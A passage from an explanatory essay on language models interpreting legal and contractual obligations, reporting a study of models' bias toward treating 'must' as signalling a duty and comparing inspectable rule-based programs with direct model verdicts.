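| GPT-4o | 6 | 99 | 2 | 98 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 99 | 4 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 93 | 1 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 100 | 0 | 54 |
| Gemma 9B | 90 | 100 | 1 | 89 |
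| Qwen 7B | 39 | 97 | 2 | 88 |

GPT-4o's classifications depended almost entirely on the added words. It classified "I must play with the boy's cars" as a duty and usually missed the technician's duty when the sentence lacked a word such as "must".

People respond to these words too, but less strongly. Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how strongly sentences implied an obligation. Adding "must" to everyday sentences raised people's average rating from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. The two scales may not match, since people's ratings started at 1 and the model's apparently at 0, but the model's increase is far larger.

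Some of the effect probably comes from the question the models were asked. "I must play with the boy's cars" has the grammar of an obligation, even if nobody is obliged to play. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models gave almost no positive answers for everyday sentences, with or without "must", but other models still showed the bias.

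The words also had little consistent effect on a different task. In 110 examples, somebody had an obligation and then couldn't easily fulfil it, such as a volunteer with a family emergency on the day of a shift. The models judged whether the person still had to comply, and adding "must" didn't reliably produce a yes.

Examples in the prompt reduced the bias. In a separate test on everyday sentences containing such words, the models classified an average of 88% as duties with no examples, 41% with four examples and 28% when they also had to explain their reasoning. They still recognised about 95% of the sentences about roles. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

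The same bias could cause two kinds of mistake in a translation, though Park and colleagues didn't ask the models to write programs or judge breaches. If a shop's terms promise that "orders leave our warehouse within 48 hours", a model might omit the duty because the sentence lacks "must". It might also invent a duty if the same page tells customers that they "must see our new sofas".

### A wrong rule and a wrong verdict

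Suppose a model translates the marketplace's terms and writes `counts_as(handed_over, supply, market48)` by mistake. The program then finds that the shop complied with the marketplace's rule for order 5. A reviewer who knows the terms can find the faulty line, replace `handed_over` with `received` and run the program again. The correction applies to every order, and comparing the two runs shows which verdicts changed.

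If the model instead reads the terms and the log and outputs only a verdict that the shop complied, the reviewer can't tell whether it misinterpreted "supplied", added 48 to 100 incorrectly or overlooked the time of receipt. The reviewer can ask for a reason, but the reason may be poor evidence of what went wrong. Park and colleagues note that models sometimes justify an obligation by pointing only to the word "must". Correcting the verdict for order 5 also doesn't ensure a correct verdict for order 6.

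A wrong rule can do more damage before anyone notices it, because it affects every case it covers. People can also read a rule and miss the mistake. The faulty rule for abandoned babies looks reasonable until someone tries it on a baby with unknown parents, so testing rules on cases is as important as reading them. Sergot and colleagues ran their program on real and hypothetical people, and a user could ask how it had reached an answer and see the rules it had used. For Peter, born in the UK on 3 May 1983 to a father called William, it could trace his citizenship back to section 1(1).

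Direct judgement has an advantage in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose the courier leaves a parcel with a neighbour at hour 145 and the customer collects it at hour 150. The program has no counts-as rule for neighbours, so it derives a violation under the marketplace's norm. A model that reads the terms might correctly treat leaving the parcel with a neighbour as delivery, or at least flag that the terms don't settle the question.

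A programmer can combine the two methods. The program can calculate deadlines and apply exceptions, and use the model only to interpret terms the program can't define, a job that Sergot and colleagues gave to the user. If the model classifies leaving a parcel with a neighbour as supply, the programmer can record this as `counts_as(left_with_neighbour, supply, market48)`. Others can then inspect that line, apply it to later orders and remove it if a court disagrees. COHUBICOL's objection still applies, because a model has no more authority than a user to decide what a legal term means.
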